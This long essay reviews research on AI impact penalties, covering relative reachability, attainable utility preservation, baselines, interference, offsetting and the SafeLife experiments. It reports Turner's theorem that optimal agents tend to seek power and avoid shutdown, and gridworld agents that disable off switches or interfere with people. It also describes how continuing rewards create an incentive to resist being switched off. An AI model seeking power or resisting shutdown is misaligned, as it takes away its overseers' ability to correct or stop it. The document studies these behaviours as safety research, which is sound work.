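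Krakovna's reply was almost entirely technical. She worried that the measures would count things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, and that every action has large effects nobody can foresee. She recommended testing the measures in environments more complex than gridworlds, such as Atari games, to find out whether these problems were fatal.

SafeLife was a successful step in that direction. Krakovna called the results encouraging in 2021, though she noted that nobody had yet run the basic tests in realistic surroundings, such as a room with walls and vases. The two researchers left after their largest experiment had succeeded, so technical failure does not fully explain why they moved on. This is especially true of Turner, who had doubted the usefulness of impact measures since before the experiment, for reasons that did not depend on its result.

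### Working on a penalty without expecting to use it

Turner was still researching impact measures, with about two years of his PhD left, when he wrote that he had no good account of how they would scale to AGI or how to get everyone to use them. He was excited about "deconfusion", which means clarifying a subject until people can reason about it without talking nonsense. A commenter on Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* (2019), evidently Turner, accepted the criticism that low-impact AGI could not do very ambitious things, at least for the time being. But he called this irrelevant to the main reasons for excitement, because the same mathematics could be used to define power and explain why agents seek it.

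That mathematics grew directly out of attainable utility preservation. Averaging attainable utility over many possible goals gives a measure of the agent's power in state $s$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = (1-\gamma)\;\operatorname*{average}_{R}\;\frac{V_R(s) - R(s)}{\gamma}$$

The average is over reward functions $R$ drawn from a chosen distribution, and $V_R(s)$ is the utility the agent could attain from $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent receives it whatever it does next. Dividing by $\gamma$ makes the next step's reward count in full, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the total into an average per step.

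We can add a seventh state, in which the agent is off for good, to the earlier corridor with random rewards. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the agent's power is the average value of the best state it can reach. That is 7/8 while the vase is whole and the agent can reach all seven states, 4/5 once the vase is broken and it can reach only four, and 1/2 once the agent is off and has only that state.

Each of the seven states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that starts with the vase whole does best to stay switched on under six out of seven reward functions, even though none of them includes a term for survival. Turner's *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proved a general version of this result. In environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A 2022 follow-up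 extended the theory beyond perfectly optimal agents.

Before this work, people argued about power-seeking largely by analogy, for instance by asking whether chimpanzees try to take over the world. With the theorem, they had a precise statement to argue about.

Krakovna also told AXRP that the conceptual work would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built an impact measure into an AGI. It produced the idea of interference, in which an agent stops changes that people would have made, and she connected this with human autonomy. The small test worlds could also reveal faults in reward functions that an AI learns from people, whether or not those functions measure impact.

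### Looking back

Turner finished his PhD in 2022 and published a list of the mistakes he had made during it. He called attainable utility preservation "pointless" for aligning AGI, though he was still delighted that preserving an agent's ability to pursue one random objective could make it behave cautiously in a complicated world. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He thought he had stayed because the problems were familiar and well defined, and because proving new theorems felt good whether or not they helped.

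That spring another researcher, Quintin Pope, had brought Turner a different approach to alignment, based on how people acquire their values. Turner gave it only about a 5 percent chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to a solution, but it made him more hopeful about alignment in general and less hopeful about several older approaches, including his own. He noticed that it contained no specific argument against them, and he did not say that a new technical objection had changed his mind. He suspected that he had never had much hope for the older approaches and could admit this only once he had another reason for optimism.

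Krakovna commented on the post that she agreed impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and that she had moved on too. She did not give her reasons, so it is unclear whether the technical problems she had listed in 2019 were decisive. But she asked why Turner regretted the work on power-seeking, which seemed useful to her. Turner answered that it was hard to imagine anyone saying, in retrospect, that alignment might have failed without it. Krakovna replied that she could imagine it, since researchers might build on the theory to design systems that do not seek power, or seek it only within safe limits. She had also often referred colleagues at DeepMind to the paper, because machine-learning researchers found a formal result at a major conference more persuasive than older, informal essays.

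Turner has since become more critical of that theory than Krakovna was. In October 2024 he wrote that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal, whereas in practice reward is a training signal, and a trained network need not pursue it. He sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people about real systems. The theorem about optimal agents still holds, but he doubts that it helps predict what reinforcement learning will produce. By Turner's own account, the penalties themselves had not yet mattered for AGI, so the best case for the impact research rests on the concepts it clarified and the people it persuaded.

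In the same reflections, Turner explained that between 2018 and 2021 he had expected AGI to take longer and to come through real-world robots and deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn from reward. Instead, AI systems learned language and, with it, general concepts. The standard example of a cleaning robot that breaks vases to save time now seemed "quaint" to him, because a robot with a language model inside it would be unlikely to take a request to clean the floor so literally.

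Some of the lost momentum was part of a general move away from the theoretical alignment research of the late 2010s, so it is little evidence about impact measures in particular. The safety researcher who writes as LawrenceC recalled in *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* that in 2018 he considered inferring human values from behaviour one of the most important problems. He later judged most of his own work on it "basically useless" and came to favour research with fast experimental feedback. Turner gave similar reasons for turning to experiments at the end of 2022: AI was moving quickly, he wanted to make a concrete difference, and he was tired of arguing on LessWrong.

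### Which of these reasons could better world models change?

A better world model would help most with the technical reasons. One item on Turner's 2019 list was that a measure might miss impactful actions if the agent could not predict their results about as well as a person can. Accurate prediction would remove that problem. It might also make the penalty easier to compute. The version of attainable utility preservation that passed the off-switch test needed simulated rollouts, and an agent that already plans with a learned model could use that model to run them. Designers would still have to spend time finding a suitable penalty weight, and the agent would still give up some performance on its task.

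The doubts about usefulness would mostly remain even with better world models. A developer could still gain an advantage by lowering the penalty's weight, even if calculating the penalty took no effort. Christiano's objection would be just as strong if every agent predicted its own effects perfectly, because it concerns what happens when people hand over more and more decisions to machines that each do roughly what someone asked.

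The change in the field is a harder problem for anyone hoping to revive the penalties. Turner thought a robot with a language model might well break vases because it mispredicted the results of its actions. A penalty that relied on the same predictions would not prevent this. With better predictions, a robot that understood what its owner wanted would avoid the vase even without a penalty. So for this kind of accident, a better model would make the penalty work but also remove much of the need for it.

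Turner thought attainable utility preservation might still help train AI agents to check with him before doing anything with a large impact. It could be combined with a value head, an extra output that lets a language model estimate future reward. But he added that simply asking the agent to check in might be enough.

Better models could help most with the problems Krakovna still considered open in 2021. She wanted the measures to work in realistic environments and in ones the agent can only partly observe, and she hoped to define them in terms of concepts the agent had learned by doing tasks for people. She expected any good measure to keep the idea of preserving options. She was less confident about the baseline, since every proposal so far had drawbacks, and she thought there might be no good answer.

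## Was the missing piece a better baseline?

An impact penalty has to compare the world with a baseline, and researchers have tried three. Suppose a robot starts work in a kitchen at noon and acts once an hour. At one o'clock it waits while its owner eats the sandwich on the counter. At two it moves a chair, and at three it washes a cup. The table shows what each baseline counts as the robot's impact just after three.

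| Baseline | World used for comparison | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The kitchen at noon | Sandwich eaten, chair moved, cup clean |
| Inaction | The kitchen at three if the robot had done nothing since noon | Chair moved, cup clean |
| Stepwise inaction | The kitchen at three if the robot had done nothing in the last step only | Cup clean |

A designer can record the starting state. The other two baselines, inaction and stepwise inaction, are situations that never happened, so the agent has to work them out. The inaction baseline goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, who used a world without the AI. Later researchers instead used a policy of always choosing the no-op. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency*.

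They also pointed out that each baseline makes a different assumption about what people have already arranged to suit themselves. The starting-state baseline assumes people have arranged the room as the agent finds it. The inaction baseline assumes they have arranged whatever was under way when the agent arrived, such as a lunch someone was about to have. The stepwise baseline assumes people keep adjusting to what the agent does, so the latest situation is the one to protect.

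### Interference and offsetting

The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot if the owner eats the sandwich, so the robot has a reason to take it away. This is an example of *interference*, in which an agent lowers its penalty by preventing changes that people or nature would have caused.

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt on the way. On a scale where 1 means leaving the dish alone and 0 means pushing it off, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability or attainable utility and the starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0, so the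 penalty made the agent more likely to interfere. With either of the inaction baselines, agents scored close to 1, because the person eats the dish in the comparison world too.

The unreachability penalty also passed with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. As in the box level, the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The inaction baseline causes a different problem, which appeared in a second gridworld, Vase. A vase is travelling along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, so after the rescue the actual world differs from the baseline, and the agent may be penalized for that difference at every remaining step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. This is called *offsetting*,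 which means undoing the effects of one's earlier actions to return to the baseline.

Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ does not help. Suppose the penalty is $d$ for each step on which the two worlds differ. They differ for 17 steps if the agent leaves the vase safe and for 4 if it puts the vase back at once. Ignoring discounting, the agent earns $50 - 17\lambda d$ by leaving the vase safe and $50 - 4\lambda d$ by putting it back, so putting it back earns more for every positive $\lambda$.

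In the experiments, agents with the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability put the vase back, which scored 0. Agents with undiscounted relative reachability did not, as long as the penalty counted only losses. An agent holding a whole vase can still reach every state in which the vase is broken, so it has no loss to offset. But agents put the vase back under every version that penalised absolute differences, because those versions also penalised the extra options that a whole vase gives.

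Those are the same versions that left the off switch alone. So with the inaction baseline, penalising gains protected the off switch but caused offsetting. Turner and colleagues found the same conflict. Their agent with an inaction baseline passed the off-switch test but failed the vase test.

The stepwise baseline removes this conflict. When the agent lifts the vase, the penalty compares the result with a vase still on the belt, and the agent is penalized once. From the next step on, the baseline includes the safe vase. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well on both Sushi and Vase, and the stepwise agent from Turner's group passed all five of the tests that Turner's group used.

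### Catching delayed effects

However, the stepwise baseline takes the agent's earlier actions as given, so it can miss delayed damage. Suppose an agent puts a vase onto the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still whole, so there is no damage to penalise. By the time it breaks, the vase is already on the belt in the baseline world and breaks there too, so the agent receives no penalty.

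The remedy is the inaction rollout from the off-switch test, which compares acting once and then waiting with only waiting. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues included every later step, using the *rollout value*

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s_{t+k})$$

where $V_x$ is how well the agent can do $x$, as in the earlier formulas, and $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing.

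Let $V_x$ be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the rollout value is 1. If the agent puts it on the belt, only the first two terms are nonzero, and the value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. The loss is 0.81, or $\gamma^2$, and the penalty applies at the moment the agent acts. If the vase would instead break ten steps after the action, the loss is $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35.

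Lindner and colleagues objected that these rollouts freeze the agent after one action. In the simulation, a robot that jumps cannot prepare to land, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that would never happen. They suggested simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

The experiments did not show whether an agent could work this out for itself, because Krakovna and colleagues took the results of each no-op from a perfect model of the environment and left learning them to future work. In SafeLife, the larger gridworld, even scoring the agent requires a simulator. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* that the program runs the world for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes. It then runs the same world from the beginning to the same point without the agent, and compares where the living cells tend to be in the two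 runs.

### A crash and an open door

Two cases went wrong even when the agent could predict everything, so a good learned model would make up for the lack of a simulator but would not complete the method.

One example is a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted that an agent driving with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the comparison world ruins the upholstery anyway. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, ordinary steering becomes a high-impact action, since it leaves the agent far more capable than a crash would. Starting the comparison earlier may not help. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI takes over from a human driver at speed, so doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash.

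A better default might be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to define such a default without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues thought experts could sometimes write a safe policy by hand, though this takes time. They considered finding safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers had to solve before using impact penalties there.

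*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the other case. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should shut the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the wind will break it. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent shuts the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes both the open door and the vase's fall. Shutting the door takes an extra step and brings no reward, so the agent walks to the shop and leaves it open. The older inaction baseline compares the outcome with a closed house and an unbroken vase, which gives the agent a reason to shut the door.

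Shutting the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting. We want the agent to shut the door but not to put the vase back. The inaction baseline encourages both actions, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Krakovna had thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but she abandoned it after working through the door example.

Naiff and Goel considered a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan of fixed length with doing nothing for the same period. An agent planning one shopping trip would then shut the door. It would have no reason to reverse something it did a year ago, which other people may since have relied on. But it could still undo what a task was meant to achieve within the period, and it would miss effects that appear later.

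### Credit for future tasks

The door example comes from the paper where Krakovna derived a penalty from people's unknown future tasks. The method gives the agent extra reward for being able to complete those tasks. Without a baseline, the agent would have a reason to stop a person from eating the sushi, because eating it makes every future task involving sushi impossible.

So the method compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start. Both then attempt the same future task, and whichever reaches the goal first waits for the other. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to complete task $i$ from state $s$, the extra reward is

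$$r_{\text{future}}(s_t, b_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(b_t))}\right]$$

Here $b_t$ is the reference agent's state, $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to future tasks. $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. In the experiments, each task was to reach a particular state, and every state was equally likely to be the goal.

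Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs three steps to put flowers in a vase. If our agent also needs three, this task contributes $0.9^3$, about 0.73. If our agent has broken the vase, the task contributes 0. If our agent is only one step away, the task still contributes 0.73, so our agent gets no extra reward for becoming more capable than the default. In the sushi restaurant, the reference agent has let the person eat the dish, so it can never complete a task that involves the dish. Those tasks contribute 0 whether or not our agent takes the dish, so it has no reason to do so.

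Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as one that exists if, without the task reward, the agent can do better than by following the default policy. In a world without chance events, their method never creates one. The exponent in the formula is at least $N_i(b_t)$, so no behaviour can earn more than $\gamma^{N_i(b_t)}$ from a task, and the agent earns exactly that by following the default.

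The experiments confirmed this. In the Sushi environment, the agent without a baseline interfered once per episode, and the agent with one never did. When a neural network estimated the future rewards, the average was 0.64 interferences per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with one.

These agents estimated the effects of the no-op from their own experience and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet tried it. The results were similar to those with an exact model, so predicting the default was already feasible in 2020 in worlds this small. The paper did not try to determine which default to use. It assumed that someone supplies the default policy, and its conclusions hold for any such policy.

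### Which effects are the point of the task?

Because the future-task method uses the inaction baseline, it encourages all offsetting, good and bad. Krakovna and colleagues proposed to prevent the bad kind through the task reward. The designer should reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, rather than once for taking it off the belt. The agent would then lose reward by breaking the vase. They thought it was fair to leave this to the task reward, since it is supposed to describe what the agent should achieve.

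Krakovna told AXRP that she had come to think the original reward was badly designed anyway. In an early version of the level, the agent kept pushing the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly. She fixed this by changing the level so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to this solution. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also outweigh the penalty for other damage. For example, if the agent earns a lot for every step the vase stays whole, it may wreck the conveyor belt to protect the vase. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit as it works. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

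The shutdown objection is especially serious because the future-task method doesn't penalise gains in ability. Neither did the version of relative reachability that let the agent disable its off switch.

On AXRP, Filan raised a broader difficulty using the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they otherwise would not have done, all of which departs from the baseline. To stop the agent from undoing these effects, the reward would have to cover all the good consequences of the cure. This is much like the original problem of listing every vase, except that the list is now of things to keep. Krakovna agreed that such consequences would be hard to specify and hard to separate from side effects. She suggested resetting the baseline when the agent finishes a task, but found this "a bit hacky".

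Lindner and colleagues proposed telling good offsetting from bad with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly causes. The agent should leave alone anything that follows from the goal state, because that is a consequence of the task, but it may undo anything else. The vase stays whole because it is off the belt, so the agent must not put it back on the belt. The open front door is not a result of arriving at the shop, so the agent may shut it.

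This handles both examples, but the researchers say it works only for tasks with a definite goal state. It also has trouble with tasks that have unwanted consequences. On AXRP, Krakovna and Filan discussed an agent that builds a nuclear power station, which then causes pollution. We want the agent to clean up the pollution and leave the electricity supply alone. If both come from running the finished station, both follow from the goal state, and the graph doesn't distinguish them, even though people wanted the station for its electricity.

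### What could a world model supply?

An agent needs predictions both to avoid interfering and to catch delayed effects. To leave the sushi alone, it must know that the person would have eaten it anyway, and to avoid putting the vase on the belt, it must foresee the fall. A learned world model can make these predictions to the extent that it is accurate. It could also simulate the robot following its own policy after a jump, as Lindner and colleagues wanted, instead of freezing in mid-air.

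The inaction baseline requires a harder prediction than the stepwise one. The stepwise baseline requires only a forecast of what will happen from now on if the agent waits. The inaction baseline requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a person who has a 10 percent chance of walking into the room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop this person, and in the other 90 percent of cases it should not break the vase itself, so it needs to know which case it is in rather than average over both. In a simulator, researchers can fix the random numbers and run the world again, but Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this anywhere else. Which case the agent is in is a question of fact, so a world model might infer the answer from evidence such as footsteps in the corridor, though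 sometimes the agent will not be able to tell.

To tell good offsetting from bad, the agent needs to understand the task. It may predict perfectly that shutting the door will save one vase and that returning the other to the belt will break it. But it could still not know which effects its owner cares about. A model that has learned only how objects move will not help with this. A model that has also learned from human writing may help, since almost anyone would guess that a person who wants a vase rescued wants it to stay rescued. That guess is an interpretation of the request and could be wrong in unusual cases.

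The agent driving the car lacks a standard for judging its driving. It already knows that the car will crash if it does nothing, and that it is supposed to drive, so a better forecast or a better understanding of the task would not supply that standard. The standard could be a car that stays in its lane, one that pulls over, or one controlled by a typical driver. A world model could predict the result of each, and could even learn what typical drivers do. But if typical drivers speed, somebody still has to decide whether speeding should be the default.

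Work on the concept of harm reaches the same conclusion. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) judges whether an action did harm by comparing it with a default action, which the practitioner has to choose. The paper likens this to choosing the comparison in a medical trial. A new drug can be compared with a placebo or with an existing drug, and the definition of a treatment effect does not determine which comparison is right.

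More recent work also leaves the default to the designer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* changes how attainable utility preservation scores actions and sets the penalty weight, but neither change concerns the baseline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, count an agent as detrimental if people would have been better off had nobody deployed it, and they call the value attained in that case the "baseline value". This is a reasonable choice for their purpose of separating harmful systems from those that merely do their job badly.

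The choice matters a great deal when somebody is already in trouble. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that bad outcomes of the default policy do not count as the agent's side effects, because the agent did not cause them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows a possible consequence in gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned reward for reaching a goal quickly. Its side-effect penalty used random auxiliary rewards and a stepwise inaction baseline, and counted only losses.

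In one level, the vat with the trapped person stood on the shortest route. At the end of training, an agent without the penalty smashed the vat and freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes, but only because that was the fastest way through. With the penalty added, the figure was 0.3 percent. In the three other levels with a trapped person, the agent with the penalty rescued the person in at most 0.2 percent of episodes. This behavior follows from the formula, because smashing a vat destroys options, while leaving a person inside changes nothing compared with doing nothing.

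Tong and colleagues raised the rescue rate above 99 percent in all four levels by adding a reward for improving the other person's prospects. They kept the stepwise baseline, so their result shows that a designer can sometimes make up for a poor default elsewhere in the reward. But the researchers chose to count the person's prospects and decided how much weight to give them; the agent did not learn from its predictions that a person matters more than a vat.

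### An agent with a standing duty

The same difficulty would arise in ordinary office work. Imagine a software agent that maintains a company's website and has an excellent world model. It restarts crashed programs, installs security updates and renews the certificate that lets browsers trust the site. If it does nothing, the certificate expires and customers can't get in. The agent can predict all of this.

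With the starting-state baseline, the agent would treat every new order and customer account as a change from how things were when it began work. This would give it a reason to block them, just as the agent in the sushi restaurant had a reason to take the dish.

With the inaction baseline, after a year the agent would be comparing the company with one whose website had been down for most of that year. Krakovna raised the general problem on AXRP that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted grows less like the real one and less relevant. A penalty on losses alone would also be very lenient, because if the company would have lost its customers without the agent, the agent would receive only a small penalty for deleting their records.

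The stepwise baseline keeps the comparison recent but doesn't solve the problem. On the night the certificate is due to expire, the site goes down in the rollout for doing nothing. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the site is up, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If nobody would repair the site, this goal is worth 10 with a renewed certificate and 0 without one. Renewing the certificate therefore changes the attainable value by 10, as much as permanently shutting down a healthy site would. A penalty that counts gains would heavily penalize the agent for doing its job, while one that counts only losses wouldn't penalize it for letting the certificate expire, because doing nothing is the default.

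Comparing with a world in which the company never deployed the agent is also ambiguous. A human engineer would probably have had the job and renewed the certificate, so neglect would count as a loss. But the company might instead have bought another agent or hired a worse engineer. Similarly, Armstrong and Levinstein noted that if their AI failed to start, people would probably just try to turn it on again.

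The company could instead set the default directly. One option is the usual maintenance routine, so that renewing the certificate counts as no impact and skipping it counts as a large one. Another is to call an engineer and wait, which is safer when the agent has misunderstood something but worse when the site is down at three in the morning. The agent's world model can estimate how long the site would be down under each default. The company has to decide how much downtime it will accept in return for having a person check the work.

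Many workplaces have already recorded this decision in maintenance schedules and instructions for the night shift. An agent that can read these documents could use them to set its baseline. But someone would have to write suitable instructions for each job and keep them up to date, and impact penalties were appealing partly because they would spare designers this work.

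## Was the missing piece a better description of the world?

Relative reachability counts every possible state of the world, so its result depends on how the designer describes the world. The corridor with one vase had six states, but a real room has far too many to list, and most of the differences between them don't matter to anyone.

### The cost of comparing every state

Krakovna and colleagues computed the reachability between every pair of states in their gridworlds. Suppose a designer describes a room by yes-or-no features, such as whether the door is open. Each new feature doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs. Thirty features give $2^{30}$ states, about a billion, and $2^{60}$ pairs, about $10^{18}$. A table with one byte per pair would fill more than a million one-terabyte drives.

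Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure was not tractable beyond gridworlds. They suggested using a set of representative states instead, with the agent learning how to reach each one, but someone would have to decide which states are representative.

Researchers have since found a cheaper way to approximate all the pairs at once. It uses the *successor measure*, which records how often an agent following a given policy will visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes how two neural networks, $F$ and $B$, can approximate it:

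$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')}$$

Here $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$ is the successor measure of state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi_z$. The list of numbers $z$ identifies the policy, and $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in a reference set of states. $F$ and $B$ each produce a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the estimate. The networks compute the lists when needed, without storing a number for every pair.

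The same networks also give the value of any reward function, because that value depends only on how often the agent will visit each state and how much reward it gets there. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent trained this way can find a near-optimal policy for any reward in its environment with little or no extra computation. Attainable utility preservation needs this for its auxiliary rewards, and a reward of 1 for a single state would give something close to reachability. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the method to work from 2021, the year after the last major papers on the two penalties.

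So the number of pairs is probably no longer a decisive obstacle. But a short list of numbers cannot preserve every difference between states, and the training does not favour the differences people care about.

### Dust and vases

Relative reachability would have trouble with a real room even with unlimited computation, because it gives every state the same weight. Suppose that walking across a room permanently disturbs ten specks of dust, and that each speck is a yes-or-no feature, like the vase. Each permanent change halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty is $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 0.9990, for walking around the vase and $1 - 2^{-11}$, or 0.9995, for walking through it. Without the dust, the penalties would be 0 and 0.5.

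The dust has reduced the extra penalty for breaking the vase from 0.5 to 0.0005. To protect the vase, the designer would need a penalty weight $\lambda$ about a thousand times higher, and the agent would then never cross the room.

A coarser description would help, because an agent that cannot see dust treats all arrangements of dust as the same state. But Krakovna pointed out in 2019 that some things people care about, such as poisonous gas, are also hard to perceive. She suspected that no impact measure could be useful without containing some information about human values. She thought this was acceptable as long as the measure was easier to design than a full account of those values.

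Turner thought attainable utility preservation avoided the problem because it measures changes in what the agent can achieve, which doesn't require measuring how different two states are. He imagined a choice between rotating a part of the universe that nobody can visit and ruining the Earth while leaving one person enough to survive. Relative reachability assigns the rotation the maximum impact, since it makes every state the person could otherwise have reached unreachable. But the rotation barely affects what the person can achieve, whereas ruining the Earth affects it a great deal.

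This example assumes a person with ordinary goals. Krakovna expected random goals to depend mostly on irrelevant details such as the positions of air molecules. Turner expected random goals to work anyway, because most goals need the same resources. An agent that has been switched off, for example, cannot produce whatever arrangement of molecules it wants.

A simple calculation suggests that both were partly right. Suppose a random goal gives points for having each of 1,000 features in a particular condition, and one of those features is the vase. On average, an agent that breaks the vase loses at most about a thousandth of the points. It can lose ten times as much by permanently disturbing ten specks of dust, and it loses all the points if it is switched off. Random goals of this kind would work for detecting large changes in the agent's power, Turner's main concern, but they would hardly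 protect a vase.

### One random goal in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger set of test worlds. It noted that both penalties needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli made the main attempt to do so the following year, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

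SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its number of living neighbours determines whether it is alive at the next step. SafeLife adds an agent, walls, movable crates and cells of different colours. The agent sees a 25-by-25 window of cells. It can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. Cells next to the agent cannot come to life or die, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking up to it. Even if each visible cell could only be alive or dead, there would be about $10^{188}$ possible views.

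An agent in SafeLife could never learn to pursue the earlier kind of auxiliary reward, with a random value for each state, because it would hardly ever see the same state twice. The researchers therefore computed the auxiliary reward from a compressed picture of the board, in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and collected images of the screen. The researchers shrank these to small greyscale images and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an image and the other reconstructs it. The compressed version was a single number.
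2. This number became the only auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, the agent learned how much of it each action would let it collect.
3. The researchers froze these estimates, used them to compute the penalty, and trained a new agent on the actual task for 3.9 million steps. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent could start learning the task before the penalty became large.

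In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas. One of these was an easy version, one had more green patterns to avoid, and one had spawners that produced yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, the agent earned reward for removing red cells. The green patterns did not affect the reward in any task and served only to measure side effects. An agent that left them alone had a side-effect score of 0, and disturbing one pattern typically added about 4.

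The main comparison was with an agent trained without a penalty, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility preservation, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty | Result of penalising every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward |
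| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Create cells, random spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |

The simple penalty, which counts changed cells, prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the tasks. When nothing changes unless the agent acts, that count nearly measures the damage directly. The penalty failed when the spawners kept changing the board, and attainable utility preservation had its clearest success there.

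Another version of the penalty replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. In the task with spawners, it earned as much reward as the autoencoder version and prevented 48 percent of the side effects. When the task was to remove red cells, it did no better than having no penalty.

In these results, the agents played the same eight levels they had trained on. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, the researchers also gave the agent a new level in every episode. The best version then caused 22 percent fewer side effects than an agent without a penalty and earned about the same reward. In the same runs, the standard version on eight levels caused 48 percent fewer, well below the 72 percent in the main experiment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggests in its appendix that performance depended on which levels the program generated.

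The penalty weight still had to be chosen carefully. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easy task and used them on every task, which is more realistic than choosing a new weight for each test. But on the easy task, raising the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

### Why was one goal enough?

The success with a single random goal surprised the researchers, since the much smaller box level had needed about five. They again guessed that abilities rise and fall together. If destroying patterns makes most goals harder, almost any goal will reveal the damage.

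But adding auxiliary rewards made the results worse, when on this account they should have been at least as good. With two auxiliary rewards, the results were slightly worse than with one. With four, the agent's reward fell to 9.6 and its side effects rose from 2.19 to 3.77. With eight, it earned almost no reward. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. Compressing the image to more than one number also tended to increase side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder to learn.

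They also suspected that the penalty was helping the agent learn the task, because once penalised training began, the agent improved faster than the one without a penalty. Perhaps the penalty discouraged pointless activity, such as creating and destroying cells. An agent that does less of this will disturb fewer patterns, even if its auxiliary goal carries little information about what the patterns are worth.

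The compression may have worked because SafeLife contains so little. An autoencoder limited to one number can reconstruct images best if that number tracks whatever varies most between them. In SafeLife, this probably depends largely on the number and type of cells in view, which are the things the agent can damage. In images from a kitchen camera, the lighting and the camera's position would probably vary most. A vase measuring 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.3 percent of a 350 by 350 image, so a single number might not reflect the vase at all.

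The experiment therefore gives Turner's side some support, since the goal did not have to be about green patterns. The method also coped with some irrelevant change, in the form of random yellow cells. But a few spawners only mildly test Krakovna's objection, which was about a world where irrelevant details vastly outnumber the things people care about.

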